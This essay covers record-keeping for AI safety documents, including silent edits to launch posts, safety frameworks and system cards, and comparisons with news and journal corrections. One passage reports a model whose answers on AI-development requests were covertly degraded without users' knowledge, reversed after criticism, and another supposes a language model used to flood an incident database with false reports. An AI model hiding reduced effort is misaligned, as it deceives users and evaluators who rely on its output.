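An open incident database accepts submissions from strangers, and some will be malicious. Someone could submit a false accusation against a neighbour, or a file that is illegal to possess. If an append-only store kept every submission in full, each organisation with a copy would have to either break the law or delete part of a record that is meant to be permanent.

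The first defence is for editors to review submissions before logging them. The second is to keep all text and files out of the log, including titles, file names and web addresses, since any of these can contain an accusation. Submitters can abuse even the hash field if they fill it in themselves. It holds 32 bytes, and "Joe Bloggs stole from his firm" takes only 30. The database should therefore compute every hash itself, with a salt that the submitter can't choose.

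Flooding the database with false reports is an easier attack. If someone uses a language model to write 500 believable incident reports overnight, and an editor needs five minutes to reject each one, rejecting them all takes about 42 hours. A history that logged every submission would also keep the false reports permanently. Limiting submissions per person would help. Logging only accepted reports would help too, but editors could then reject a genuine report without leaving a public trace. Publishing regular counts of rejected reports, grouped by reason, would at least let outsiders see a sudden jump.

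A company can also flood its own history. It might make 40 changes to punctuation and links in a week and lower one test threshold in the middle of them. Someone reading the changelog from top to bottom could easily miss the lowered threshold. The remedy is to compare the versions from before and after that week, which shows the net effect of all the edits.

Critics can mislead readers too. A screenshot of a deleted sentence looks damning if the critic doesn't mention that the company moved the sentence to another page or replaced it with a stricter one. Readers can check the complete versions, but the screenshot may spread faster than the explanation.

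Readers may treat the log itself as evidence of honesty. A developer might advertise its system card as "cryptographically verified", and many readers would think someone had checked the test results. The label next to a logged document should state only what the log proves, for example, "Version 4, logged March 3. Nobody has checked its contents for accuracy." Marketing departments are unlikely to choose this wording, so any rule that requires a log should also prescribe the label.

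### Removals that outsiders can't check

The hardest abuse to prevent is giving a false reason for a removal. A developer could delete a sentence from a system card and write "personal data" in the tombstone, whether the sentence contained an employee's phone number or reported a failed test. The salt prevents outsiders from testing guesses about the deleted text, so it hides the failed test as well as it hides the phone number.

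Hashing each sentence separately narrows the problem, because readers can see that the developer removed one sentence and left the rest alone. But that sentence could be the one that reported a failed test. A company that often removed text from system cards on privacy grounds would raise suspicion, because system cards rarely need to name private individuals. Security is a more useful pretext, because genuine security removals are common enough that a false one wouldn't stand out, and only an expert can judge them.

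An independent reviewer with access to the sealed copy could check the stated reason. The burden of proof could also depend on who asks for the removal. *Hurbain* required a substantiated claim of serious harm before a court could order a newspaper to alter its archive. A similar test would suit a company that wants to remove part of its own safety record. It would be too harsh on a scam victim, who shouldn't have to prove serious harm to have an unnecessary mention of their name removed from an incident database.

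But the sealed copy is a problem for victims, because it preserves the name they asked the editors to erase. The EDPB expects operators to delete personal data once they have no further purpose for it. A reviewer could destroy the sealed text after, say, 90 days, but then nobody could reopen a bad decision.

Someone also has to do the reviewing. State attorneys general and the EU's AI Office could plausibly hold and review the largest developers' documents. AIID has no regulator, so its editors would have to find a library or university willing to hold names that victims want people to forget.

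## How AI companies have revised published safety claims

People disagree about whether AI companies silently change documents in ways that matter, and the evidence so far is a handful of cases. In a few, the company edited the document without announcing it. More often, the company announced the change but left something out of the summary that most people read. Sometimes the AI system changes and the company doesn't update the document describing it.

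### The GPT-6 Astra launch post

The best-documented silent edits are to OpenAI's September 3, 2026, launch post for its GPT-6 Astra model, a marketing page with test results, not the system card. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared snapshots of the post from an outside web archive. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, took it down, and republished it later that afternoon with different figures. Some of those figures had changed again by the next day.

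| Figure in the post | September 3, 2:23 p.m. | September 3, about 5:20 p.m. | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor, and Fable 5.1 is a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The hallucination rate measures how often a model makes things up, so lower is better. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems, and ExploitBench tests hacking skills.

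Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6% in every version of the post, but Fable 5.1's listed score changed, so Astra's lead went from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then to 14.6. On launch evening, when most people first saw the post, it showed the 19.6-point lead, twice the original.

Other changes favoured Anthropic. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI raised the scores of two Anthropic models, Fable 5.1 from 56.6% to 58.1% and Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. The higher ExploitBench score for GPT-5.6 Sol didn't help OpenAI sell the new model either. OpenAI told Forlini that it was looking into restoring the 5.5% score, because the higher one came from a setting that customers can't buy.

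OpenAI said that most test results vary by a few percentage points with the model's exact version, the software around it and the particular run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its "best estimate of available model performance". It attributed the withdrawal of the first post to a software bug, then to an internet outage, and finally to a reason that it said it couldn't disclose but was unrelated to the test results.

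Random variation could easily explain a coding score that rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. It is a weaker explanation for the nearly ten-point drop in Fable 5.1's score, especially because OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards instead of running those tests itself. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes to scores are common. He would still like companies to report what changed about the test whenever they revise a number. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said companies might be rerunning tests under different conditions until they get a better score. They also complained that Astra's system card gives almost no detail about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions, so readers had little basis for judging whether 4.2% or 2% was right.

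OpenAI reversed its change to the hallucination figures within about a day, which looks more like haste than a plan to mislead. But people who quoted the 2% figure on launch evening had no notice that it had replaced a worse one, or that OpenAI later dropped it.

OpenAI could have told readers about the changes in a changelog with one line per figure. A full version history would have shown the changes even if OpenAI hadn't listed them, but only if it included the withdrawn post, which had the original figures. A daily archive could have missed the 2% if it captured the page early in the afternoon of September 3 and next captured it after OpenAI restored the old number. Cryptographic proofs would have added little, since OpenAI didn't dispute the snapshots.

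### OpenAI's list of changes to its safety framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to testing for dangerous abilities in both its base models and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse". Fine-tuning is extra training on specialised material. The tests were meant to show the worst case, since a model fine-tuned on biology, for example, may be more useful to someone making a weapon than the version OpenAI sells.

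OpenAI replaced that text on April 15, 2025. Under *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, along with the best available tools. The framework mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released". OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models (the files that make up a trained model) private, so the new text no longer includes a general promise to fine-tune models for testing. The new approach is still stricter than testing only the public version, because producing a model that doesn't refuse may itself require separate training.

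The new framework's change log has 12 entries, some of which openly describe reductions. For example, OpenAI says it will handle the risk of mass persuasion outside the framework and give safety drills a lower priority. In the entry closest to the fine-tuning change, OpenAI promises "more detail" on how it draws out a model's full abilities and says it will consider "a range of techniques". Anyone who read only this entry would think that the testing had become more thorough. The list of improvements in OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), doesn't mention fine-tuned models either.

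Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the change and wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he said he was happy overall to see the framework updated (Goldman and Kahn 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Goldman and Kahn report no reply from OpenAI on this point. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the change log because it was incomplete. He noted that the framework had also lost its explicit commitment to look for "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody has yet identified. That commitment was one of the five main elements of the 2023 framework, and the change log doesn't mention its removal.

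As this case shows, a changelog written by the publisher can omit important changes. Readers can find the omission by comparing full versions, which Adler and Mowshowitz could do because both frameworks are public. But OpenAI had rewritten the entire document, so finding the omission required people who knew the old promises and looked for them in the new text.

OpenAI said on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This time, California law requires the company to justify any material change.

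### Anthropic's dropped commitment

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter protections at higher levels. In September 2023, it promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections on May 22, 2025. That day, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had broken its promise because its policy still didn't publicly define ASL-4.

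Anthropic had already dropped the promise seven weeks earlier, in version 2.1 of the policy. Its web page of past versions, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes that version as "minor updates" and lists three changes, but not this one. But the March 31 changelog entry in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) states that the company had "decided not to maintain a commitment" to define the next level's tests in advance. Anthropic reasoned that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, so it made more sense to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

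An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to past versions on the website. Anthropic later added that the current policy defined the abilities that would require ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests meant to show that a model was approaching those abilities. The current policy partly supports both positions. It describes the level of weapons expertise that Anthropic expects to require ASL-4 protections, but leaves the details of those protections to "a future update".

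Lovely corrected the article to add that a marked-up PDF linked from the web page discussed the change. Anthropic had disclosed the change in the PDF but left it out of the summary that people actually read, and a reporter who was looking for it missed it at first. The company could easily fix this by copying the entry about a dropped promise into the summary. Marked-up comparisons for every version would also help. As of May 2026, the web page listed them for four of the policy's seven revisions, and version 2.1 had none of its own.

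Anthropic made another disputed change on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. It narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to protect a model's weights from theft. The old version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning unusually skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new one excludes all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. On its web page, Anthropic calls this "a minor revision" to a footnote.

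Anthropic gives fuller reasons in the changelog, arguing that people who want help with a biological weapon are more likely to trick a model into answering than to steal it, and that only a few employees might be able to steal it. A commenter on Lovely's article called the change a quiet weakening, and Lovely agreed that it was a more significant retreat than the ASL-4 one.

Even an ordinary changelog showed this change, with its date and a marked-up comparison. The critics mainly want to know how many employees count as sophisticated insiders and whether Anthropic could have met the old standard on the day it released the model. A version history cannot settle either question, but an auditor with access to the company could, and could use the public history to check which standard applied on which day.

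Anthropic has also weakened commitments publicly. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than well. It also admitted then that its latest tests had been three days late. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes a changelog going back to 2023.

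### Notices on system cards

Some companies openly mark changes to their system cards. OpenAI noted on its page for the GPT-5.5 card that it had updated the card on April 24, 2026 to add information about safeguards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in its API, which lets other companies' software use the models. ConductAtlas preserved the note. xAI went further in the card for its Grok 4.1 model by explicitly correcting an error in its earlier reporting.

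The GPT-5.5 note has a date and a subject, which gives readers more information than the Astra post did. Readers would need a version history to check that OpenAI added text without removing any.

### When the system changes and the document doesn't

A system card can become misleading without a silent edit to its text, because companies keep adjusting their models after release. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a "silent update" as any significant change in how a live AI system behaves for its users that the company doesn't disclose. The company may retrain the model, or change the hidden instructions the model receives, the filters that block certain requests, or the rules that determine which model answers.

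Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and seven that host other companies' models. They assessed the nine developers with 29 questions, such as whether customers can choose a version that won't change and whether a changelog covers changes in behaviour as well as new releases. One person scored the answers from public documents and ordinary API access, saving a link, a date and a quotation for each. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. They used archived pages to reconstruct older documentation.

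The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. The companies did much better at publishing safety information than at connecting it to the product:

| What the developer does | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models version names or dates | 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
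| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 |
| Names the exact version it tested | 1 |
| Lets outsiders match the model they are using to its safety tests | 0 |

Only Anthropic names the exact version it tested. It reports testing the released version of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of the results on dangerous abilities are the highest scores across several internal versions.

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't specify which dated version produced the results. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months and used it for ten documented releases. A customer who read the safety results for the first release and kept using the name would have been relying on out-of-date evidence.

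The zero in the last row measures what outsiders can check, not how often companies secretly change their models. Abraham and Bucknall state that a low score is no evidence of deception. They scored only what was visible at one time, using a single rater, and someone else might judge borderline questions differently.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card that was out of date within days. One paragraph of the card disclosed that when the model detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, safeguards would make its answers less effective in a way that was "not visible to the user". Anthropic expected this hidden limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic. For risky questions about biology or hacking, Fable 5 instead openly switched users to a weaker model.

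Researchers found the paragraph within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the practice "appalling", and other critics described it as sabotage. Anthropic reversed course by the next day and apologised, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. In a June 11 post quoted by WinBuzzer (2026), the company announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 starting that week.

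The system card was useful here because it disclosed a limit that users couldn't have seen for themselves. An outside tester who measured Fable 5's skill at AI research through the public service might have recorded too low a score and never known why. But once Anthropic changed the safeguard, the original paragraph no longer described the product. Someone who finds the June 9 card in an archive will need the later announcement to learn that the hidden limit lasted only a few days.

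Because Anthropic announced the reversal, it wasn't a silent update in the ordinary sense. It arguably fails the stricter test that Abraham and Bucknall use for scoring, which requires a named version and an effective date, because "starting this week" isn't a date. A changelog in the system card with one dated line about the new safeguard would remove the doubt. Goldman also recalls a less open case from earlier in 2026, when developers complained that Anthropic had quietly changed its Claude Code programming tool and made it worse.

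The five levels of record-keeping all track the document, so none of them would expose a silent update unless the company also recorded changes to the system. Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies log every change to components such as filters and hidden instructions, update their documentation when a model's behaviour drifts past a set limit, and repeat the safety tests when its abilities jump. The hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployed model by a hash and keeps old versions available. If system cards included such a hash, customers could compare it with the one their provider reports. They would still have to trust the provider that the hash belongs to the model answering them, since they can't inspect the files on its servers.

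### What a systematic count would need

These cases can't show how common silent changes are. Forlini happened to have an early draft of the Astra post and snapshots from the afternoon it changed. Adler, Mowshowitz and Lovely were already critical readers of the companies' policies. Critics pay most attention to famous companies and write about changes that look bad, so harmless edits rarely get reported. Nobody knows how many harmful edits have gone unnoticed.

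A proper count of revisions would start with a fixed list of documents, chosen before anyone knows which will change. The list should include documents from smaller developers. Launch posts should be counted separately from system cards and frameworks, or many last-minute marketing edits could be counted as changes to safety evidence. The researchers would save each document as soon as it appeared, every hour or so for the first two days, and daily after that. The Astra figures changed twice in those first two days.

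They would then have to discard changes to the surrounding page. For example, on August 27, 2026, ConductAtlas logged a new list of recommended articles as an update to the GPT-5.5 system card page.

Two people should independently judge whether each remaining change affects the meaning, whether the company announced it, and whether it makes the company look better. As far as possible, they should not know which company wrote the text. Whether a change makes the company look better matters because honest corrections should sometimes make it look worse. If nearly all the unannounced changes made the company look better, that would be much stronger evidence of a problem than any single case.

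Researchers also need to report how many documents they checked, because five silent changes would be alarming among 20 documents but not among 2,000. Finding none would be reassuring only if the sample was large. If researchers followed 60 randomly chosen documents for a year and found no silent weakening of a safety claim, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the sample size.

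Companies sometimes weaken their disclosures by leaving details out of a new document instead of editing an old one. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and found that the company had stopped disclosing certain details about test material that had leaked into its training data. Such leaks can inflate a model's scores. Anthropic made this change without editing a published card, so even a perfect version history of each card would not show it. To detect such omissions, researchers would need to check every new card against a list of what the company used to report.

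Counting silent updates to the systems themselves is harder. Abraham and Bucknall suggest measuring the share of deployed versions that have no changelog entry, the share of retired versions that had no retirement notice, and the number of deployment changes for each documented change in behaviour. If a company deployed 20 versions in a year and listed 15, the share without a changelog entry would be 25%. Outsiders can see only the versions that the company names, so they would also have to send each model the same questions regularly and check whether the answers change. The terms of service at six of the nine developers restrict this kind of testing or could plausibly be read as restricting it, and Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect researchers who do it in good faith.

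## What studies of unannounced news edits show

Researchers have counted unannounced edits to news articles, but nobody has yet done the same for system cards. Like AI labs, news publishers control the web pages that other people cite and mostly decide for themselves whether to announce an edit. The counts show that publishers rarely tell readers what they changed, though it is less clear how often readers needed to know.

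### The Stony Brook count

The most direct evidence comes from *The Times They Are A-Changin’*, a study by Tsoukaladelis, Kondracki and other computer scientists at Stony Brook University. They followed 17 publishers that Americans read, from Fox News to the BBC, for nine months in 2022. Their software saved each new article as it appeared and again later. Of 608,723 articles, 166,712 (27.39%) had changed by the second capture.

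The researchers found some sign of an update on 67,449 of the changed articles, or 40.5%. Most of these had only a generic tag, such as the word "Updated" beside the date. Far fewer had a notice explaining what had changed. *HuffPost*, for example, told readers that it had updated a story to reflect a Senate vote on a Supreme Court nominee.

| Publisher | Articles that changed | Changed articles with a generic tag | Changed articles with a descriptive notice |
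|---|---|---|---|
| *The Guardian* | 50% | 100% | 0.7% |
| CNN | 45% | 97.7% | 25% |
| *The New York Times* | 47% | 38.8% | 0.7% |
| *The Washington Post* | 48% | 35.6% | 2.4% |
| *Daily Mail* | 27% | 99.9% | None found |
| Fox News | 16% | None found | 10.2% |
| Yahoo News | 25% | None found | 2.5% |
| BBC | 50% | None found | None found |

*The Guardian*'s 100% overstates what readers see, because "last modified" appears only if they click on the article's timestamp. Some publishers also put the tag on most of their articles, including ones in which the researchers detected no change, so it gives readers no reason to look more closely at any one article.

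The 40.5% figure depends heavily on which publishers are in the sample. Yahoo News supplied half of all the articles and has no generic tag. Excluding Yahoo News, about 72% of changed articles had some sign of an update. The share of changed articles with a descriptive notice is a more robust finding, because it is about 2.6% with or without Yahoo News.

### How many of the changes mattered

Tsoukaladelis and colleagues also read 50 changed paragraphs from each publisher and judged how much each had changed. The share of significant changes ranged from 2% at the *Daily Beast* to 24% at One America News, a right-wing television channel. Across all 850 paragraphs, about 10% had changed significantly, while about 59% still meant the same thing. Samples of 50 paragraphs are too small to rank publishers with similar shares.

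An earlier study of headlines points to a similar proportion. *Verba Volant, Scripta Volant* (2022) reports that 49.7% of headline changes went beyond minor spelling or grammar edits, and that 23.13% of those, or about one in nine of all headline changes, conveyed drastically different information.

The Stony Brook team also tested whether each new paragraph "follows" from the old one. They used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, to judge 500 changed paragraphs from each publisher. On average, 22.18% did not follow, which is the team's most quoted figure. The rate ranged from 12.8% at The Blaze to 42% at OAN. The researchers also read the 50-paragraph samples themselves and found almost the same average, about 22.1%. In two further samples of 1,000 paragraphs, about 18% did not follow in articles that publishers had changed within two days of publication, compared with 22% in articles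 changed later.

A paragraph can fail this test without becoming misleading. One *New York Times* article reported that Russian officials were forcing people from Kherson to the "western" side of the Dnipro river, and the newspaper changed the word to "eastern". Kherson is on the western bank, so the edit fixed a mistake. The corrected paragraph failed the test, as would one that gained a new fact. The 22% therefore includes corrections and new facts as well as changes that a reader might object to.

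### Problems with the method

Because the method captures each article only twice, it can miss an edit that the publisher later reversed, as OpenAI did with its change to GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate.

Tsoukaladelis and colleagues detected notices by searching the first and last paragraphs for certain words. They would have missed the notices that publishers sometimes put elsewhere on the page, so the true share of descriptive notices is probably a little above 2.6%. But they also counted an article as having a notice even if the notice covered only some of the changes. In 2022, *The New York Times* published several paragraphs about Elon Musk's childhood in South Africa and softened them days after publication. Its later correction dealt with other matters, such as a misspelled name.

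GPT-3 is old, and the researchers put its accuracy at about 90%. Its average agrees with the researchers' average, but its scores for some publishers differ from theirs. For *The Hill*, GPT-3 labeled 60.4% of paragraphs as following, while the researchers found 72%. Their measure of emotional tone is weaker still. Using a classifier that was right about 80% of the time, they report that 6.91% of changed paragraphs switched between positive, neutral and negative. The paper's reviewers had little confidence in that result and thought the paper overstated the danger of readers getting different versions of a story.

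Routine updates to developing stories also inflate the count of changed articles. A *Daily Mail* page about a heatwave lost almost 400 paragraphs and gained 30 as temperatures and warnings went out of date. The researchers handled live pages separately when they could identify them, but the *Daily Mail* doesn't always label its own.

Many significant changes probably went unexplained, since about 10% of the changed paragraphs were significantly different and only 2.6% of the changed articles had a descriptive notice. But Tsoukaladelis and colleagues don't report how many of the significantly changed paragraphs came from articles with a notice, so the study doesn't show whether publishers explained the changes that most needed explaining.

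### What editors change

*NewsEdits* (Spangher, Ren and colleagues, 2022) assembled a larger collection of 4.6 million versions of 1.2 million articles from 22 outlets, using trackers that had saved new versions as they appeared. At outlets known for breaking news, the median time to an update was under two hours. Sentences that editors added or deleted were more likely to contain quotations and events than sentences they left alone. This supports editors who say that many of their changes reflect incoming news.

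Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *NewsEdits 2.0*, then asked why editors had made each change. They hired journalists to label about 9,200 pairs of old and new sentences, and trained software to label millions more. The software sorted edits into facts, style and "narrative", which covers background, analysis and anecdotes:

| What the editor did | Fact | Style | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
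| Rewrote a sentence | 9% | 56% | 36% |
| Added a sentence | 30% | Under 1% | 70% |
| Deleted a sentence | 6% | 2% | 92% |

These shares are rough because the software was only moderately good at recognising factual edits, but they suggest that editors seldom change a fact when they rewrite a sentence.

The other edits can matter too. The "style" category includes changes of tone and emphasis, so it could easily include a company's change from "we will" to "we aim to" in a safety framework. Deleting background can also change how readers understand what remains. For example, a developer could leave a test score in its system card but remove the sentence explaining that testers had switched off a safeguard.

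### The defence of unmarked edits

Many editors don't consider silent edits a lapse, and some newsrooms' written policies allow them. Under The Washington Post's policy, as archived in February 2020, updates don't need a note unless there is a particular reason for one, because "the time stamp signals to readers that they are reading a developing story". The newspaper requires a notice only when it corrects a "significant mistake", which the policy doesn't define. The Virginian-Pilot (2023) also tells its staff that they needn't mark stories as updated.

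There is a good practical argument for leaving small edits unannounced. The GDELT Project's *GDG*, which tracks changes to online news, describes an Associated Press story that received 19 small edits after publication, such as "signed" becoming "has signed". Nobody would benefit from 19 notices. NewsDiffs co-founder Jennifer 8. Lee called most changes "absolutely trivial" in The Signal's *Tracking changes to hold newsrooms accountable*. Wilner (2020), a paper on preserving online news, reports that editors also argue they should improve an article whenever they can.

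Spangher, Huang and colleagues, who collect news edits, warn that people could use revision data to denigrate news outlets. They also note that publishers may have removed some text because it was libellous.

The defence is much less convincing when the edit changes what an article conveys. In March 2016, *The New York Times* published a fairly complimentary article about Bernie Sanders' record in Congress, and the Sanders campaign shared it. The text stayed the same for nearly ten hours, then editors weakened the praise and added doubts over several rounds of changes, without a note. Dean Baquet, the executive editor, responded that the story had needed more context and that adding it later was "actually pretty common" (Ingram, 2016, *The New York Times Should Be More Open About Why It Changes News*).

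The newspaper's public editor, Margaret Sullivan, disagreed and wrote that readers should have been told about the changes, which two editors defended as a matter of nuance (Poynter, 2016). She also pointed out that the article looked back at an old record and wasn't breaking news, according to iMediaEthics' *NYTimes’ Bernie Sanders Article needed more ‘Transparency,’ Public Editor Says*. The editors could therefore have added the context before publishing.

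Ingram, who criticised the newspaper, conceded that a note for every change would be unwieldy. He suggested offering the previous versions of important stories, as Wikipedia does. This answers most of the practical objection, since readers could see all 19 edits without editors having to write a notice for each.

### What notices do to trust

Publishers may also keep quiet because admitting a mistake reduces readers' trust in them. *Corrections dilemma* reports an experiment in which disclosing errors made readers' beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the news outlet, though the loss of trust was substantially smaller than the gain in accuracy. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, told News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023) that if someone else exposes the error, the outlet loses trust anyway and its readers end up less well informed.

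Newer results on whether corrections reduce trust are mixed. *Continued memory for misinformation, continued trust in the sources that spread it*, a preregistered preprint indexed in 2025, describes two experiments in which people heard news reports. When a report included a correction, listeners relied less on the false claim and trusted the source just as much. De Vos, Iordanou and Chinn (2026), in *Explain Yourself*, found that corrections to science stories reduced readers' trust in the author's expertise. Explaining why corrections are valuable improved trust in the article and author. The study is small, with 178 participants divided among four groups.

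All these experiments deal with error corrections. None compares an announced edit with the same edit discovered later, the comparison that would matter most to an AI company deciding whether to publish a changelog. If Nyhan's result applies to AI companies, a leading developer gains little by hiding a change that its critics may well find, but a small developer could expect to get away with it. This is an argument for requiring notices from every developer, so that honest companies aren't at a disadvantage.

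### Which changes to an AI document need a notice

*The Guardian*'s figures in the Stony Brook study show that a "last updated" date achieves little. An AI developer could date every system card this way and still explain its changes on fewer than one in 100 edited cards.

A rule that requires explanations also has to specify which changes need them. *The Washington Post* doesn't define "significant", and California's SB 53 doesn't define "material". Measuring how much text changed wouldn't work, because "Western" became "eastern" with a change of two letters, and reordering an entire page might change nothing of substance.

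A better test is whether someone who relied on the old text could reach a different conclusion from the new one. For a system card or safety framework, a rule could presume that a change is material if it affects any of the following:

- a test result, or the description of how testers got it
- a threshold, deadline or safeguard
- the strength of a promise, including a change from "will" to "aim to"
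- which model or version the document covers

The company could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that it had only moved a sentence. The company would still keep every version, so the test would determine only which changes need an explanation.

### Where the comparison with news fails

A developer has normally finished the tests described in a system card before releasing the model, so new events don't change the results as they would a developing news story. If a score is different a week later, the developer has corrected an error, rerun the test or changed how it measures the result, and can easily explain the change in a line. Spangher and May (2021) draw a similar distinction between news and Wikipedia in *NewsEdits*, a technical report on an early version of their data. Wikipedia's editors mostly write about settled subjects, so their edits tend to correct the text or refine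 its argument, while journalists often have to keep up with events.

AI developers also publish far less than news sites. Yahoo News published about 305,000 articles in nine months, or more than 1,100 a day, so its editors could hardly write a careful notice for each change. Even a busy AI developer releases only a few dozen system cards a year, so it can't use volume, the editors' best excuse, to justify unannounced edits.

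The news figures are not a reliable basis for estimating how often AI companies edit their documents. Newspapers change a quarter of their articles partly because events develop after publication. A company has fewer innocent reasons to change a system card, but a stronger motive to make itself look better.

Incident records are closer to news. When a self-driving car hits someone, the first reports may get the cause wrong, and an AIID editor may need to revise the description several times in a week. An "early reports, details may change" label would be reasonable at first, with every version saved. Once the facts are established, the editors should explain any later change to the cause, the harm or the company named, because by then other people will have started citing the record and including it in their counts.

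## Whether correction and retraction notices work in science

Scientific journals were correcting papers long before AI companies began publishing system cards, and most have formal rules for it. When an editor learns that a paper is seriously wrong, the journal should publish a notice that explains the problem and attach it permanently to the paper. Studies of these notices help answer two disputed questions about AI records. One is whether a notice reaches the people who relied on the old text. The other is whether a permanent record of error hurts people who admit their mistakes, as opponents of public histories predict.

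### Changes that journals didn't announce

In March 2024, René Aquarius, a researcher at Radboud University Medical Center, noticed overlapping patterns in a figure in a 2016 paper about the brain. He raised the problem on PubPeer, a website where researchers discuss published papers, and an author replied that the team was checking the original data. A month later, the journal had replaced the figure without a notice. It published a formal correction in July, after Aquarius complained to its publisher, Elsevier, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Stealth corrections’*.

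Aquarius and other volunteers then looked for similar cases. *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024) lists 131 affected articles published between 2005 and 2024. Physics World's *Seen a paper changed without notification?* (2025) reports that the journal had changed the figures, data or text in 92 of them. The other changes were to author details, ethics and conflict-of-interest statements, or the record of how the journal had handled the paper.

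The group used cases its members had found, asked other volunteers who look for errors in papers, and searched PubPeer for terms such as "no erratum" and "stealth". *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2026) added 32 articles in the same way, bringing the total to 163.

These numbers can't be used to calculate a rate. The search finds only changes that somebody noticed, usually by comparing two versions of an article, and nobody knows how many unchanged articles the volunteers looked at. The first list is also unbalanced, because 76 of its 131 articles come from one obscure cancer journal, the *Journal of the Balkan Union of Oncology*. Aquarius responded to this point in Radboudumc's *Study shows stealth corrections in scientific articles*, saying that researchers can still find these articles through PubMed, the main search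 service for medical papers.

*High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* comes closer to giving a rate of silent correction, though only for one narrow field. It identifies 243 problematic papers on a type of bleeding around the brain. By July 30, 2025, publishers had corrected 46 of them because of the researchers' findings, and had at first made one of those corrections silently. That is about 2% of the corrections, but with so few corrections the true rate could be as high as 11%. It could also be higher elsewhere, since these publishers knew that someone was watching. More often, publishers did nothing, and 157 of the 243 papers had no correction, retraction or public warning.

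Pointing out a silent change often achieves little too. Physics World reports that, of the first 131 articles, five later received a formal correction, nine an expression of concern (a warning), and 11 a retraction. Journals restored the original version of 17. These groups may overlap, so at least 89 articles had none of these outcomes.

### Cases that show a motive, or might

The publisher MDPI accounts for 19 of the 32 newer cases. In 16 of them, it moved papers from "special issues", themed collections with their own editors, to ordinary sections of its journals. All 16 papers had the special issue's editor as an author. The Directory of Open Access Journals, an index of free-to-read journals, can drop a journal if editors are authors of more than 25% of the papers in their own special issues. For example, an editor who co-wrote six of an issue's 20 papers is over the limit, at 30%. If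 the publisher moves two of those six elsewhere, the share falls to four of 18, or 22%, which is within the limit. Aquarius and colleagues believe that MDPI moved the papers to stay within this limit.

MDPI had already rejected the charge in 2024, in response to the first study. It argues in *MDPI statement* (2024) that a special issue is only a web page highlighting papers from a journal's regular issues. A paper removed from the page keeps the same text, peer review and permanent identifier, so MDPI does "not accept that a public correction notice is required".

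MDPI is right that removing the label didn't change the science, but the index relied on that label, as did anyone else checking whether editors were filling special issues with their own work. An AI incident database could cause the same problem by moving a record from "incident" to "issue" without a notice. The company's incident count would fall even if the description stayed the same.

MDPI now publishes "minor correction" notices for changes that don't affect the science. Aquarius and colleagues have found no recent cases of papers moved in this way, and they think the new notices may be the reason.

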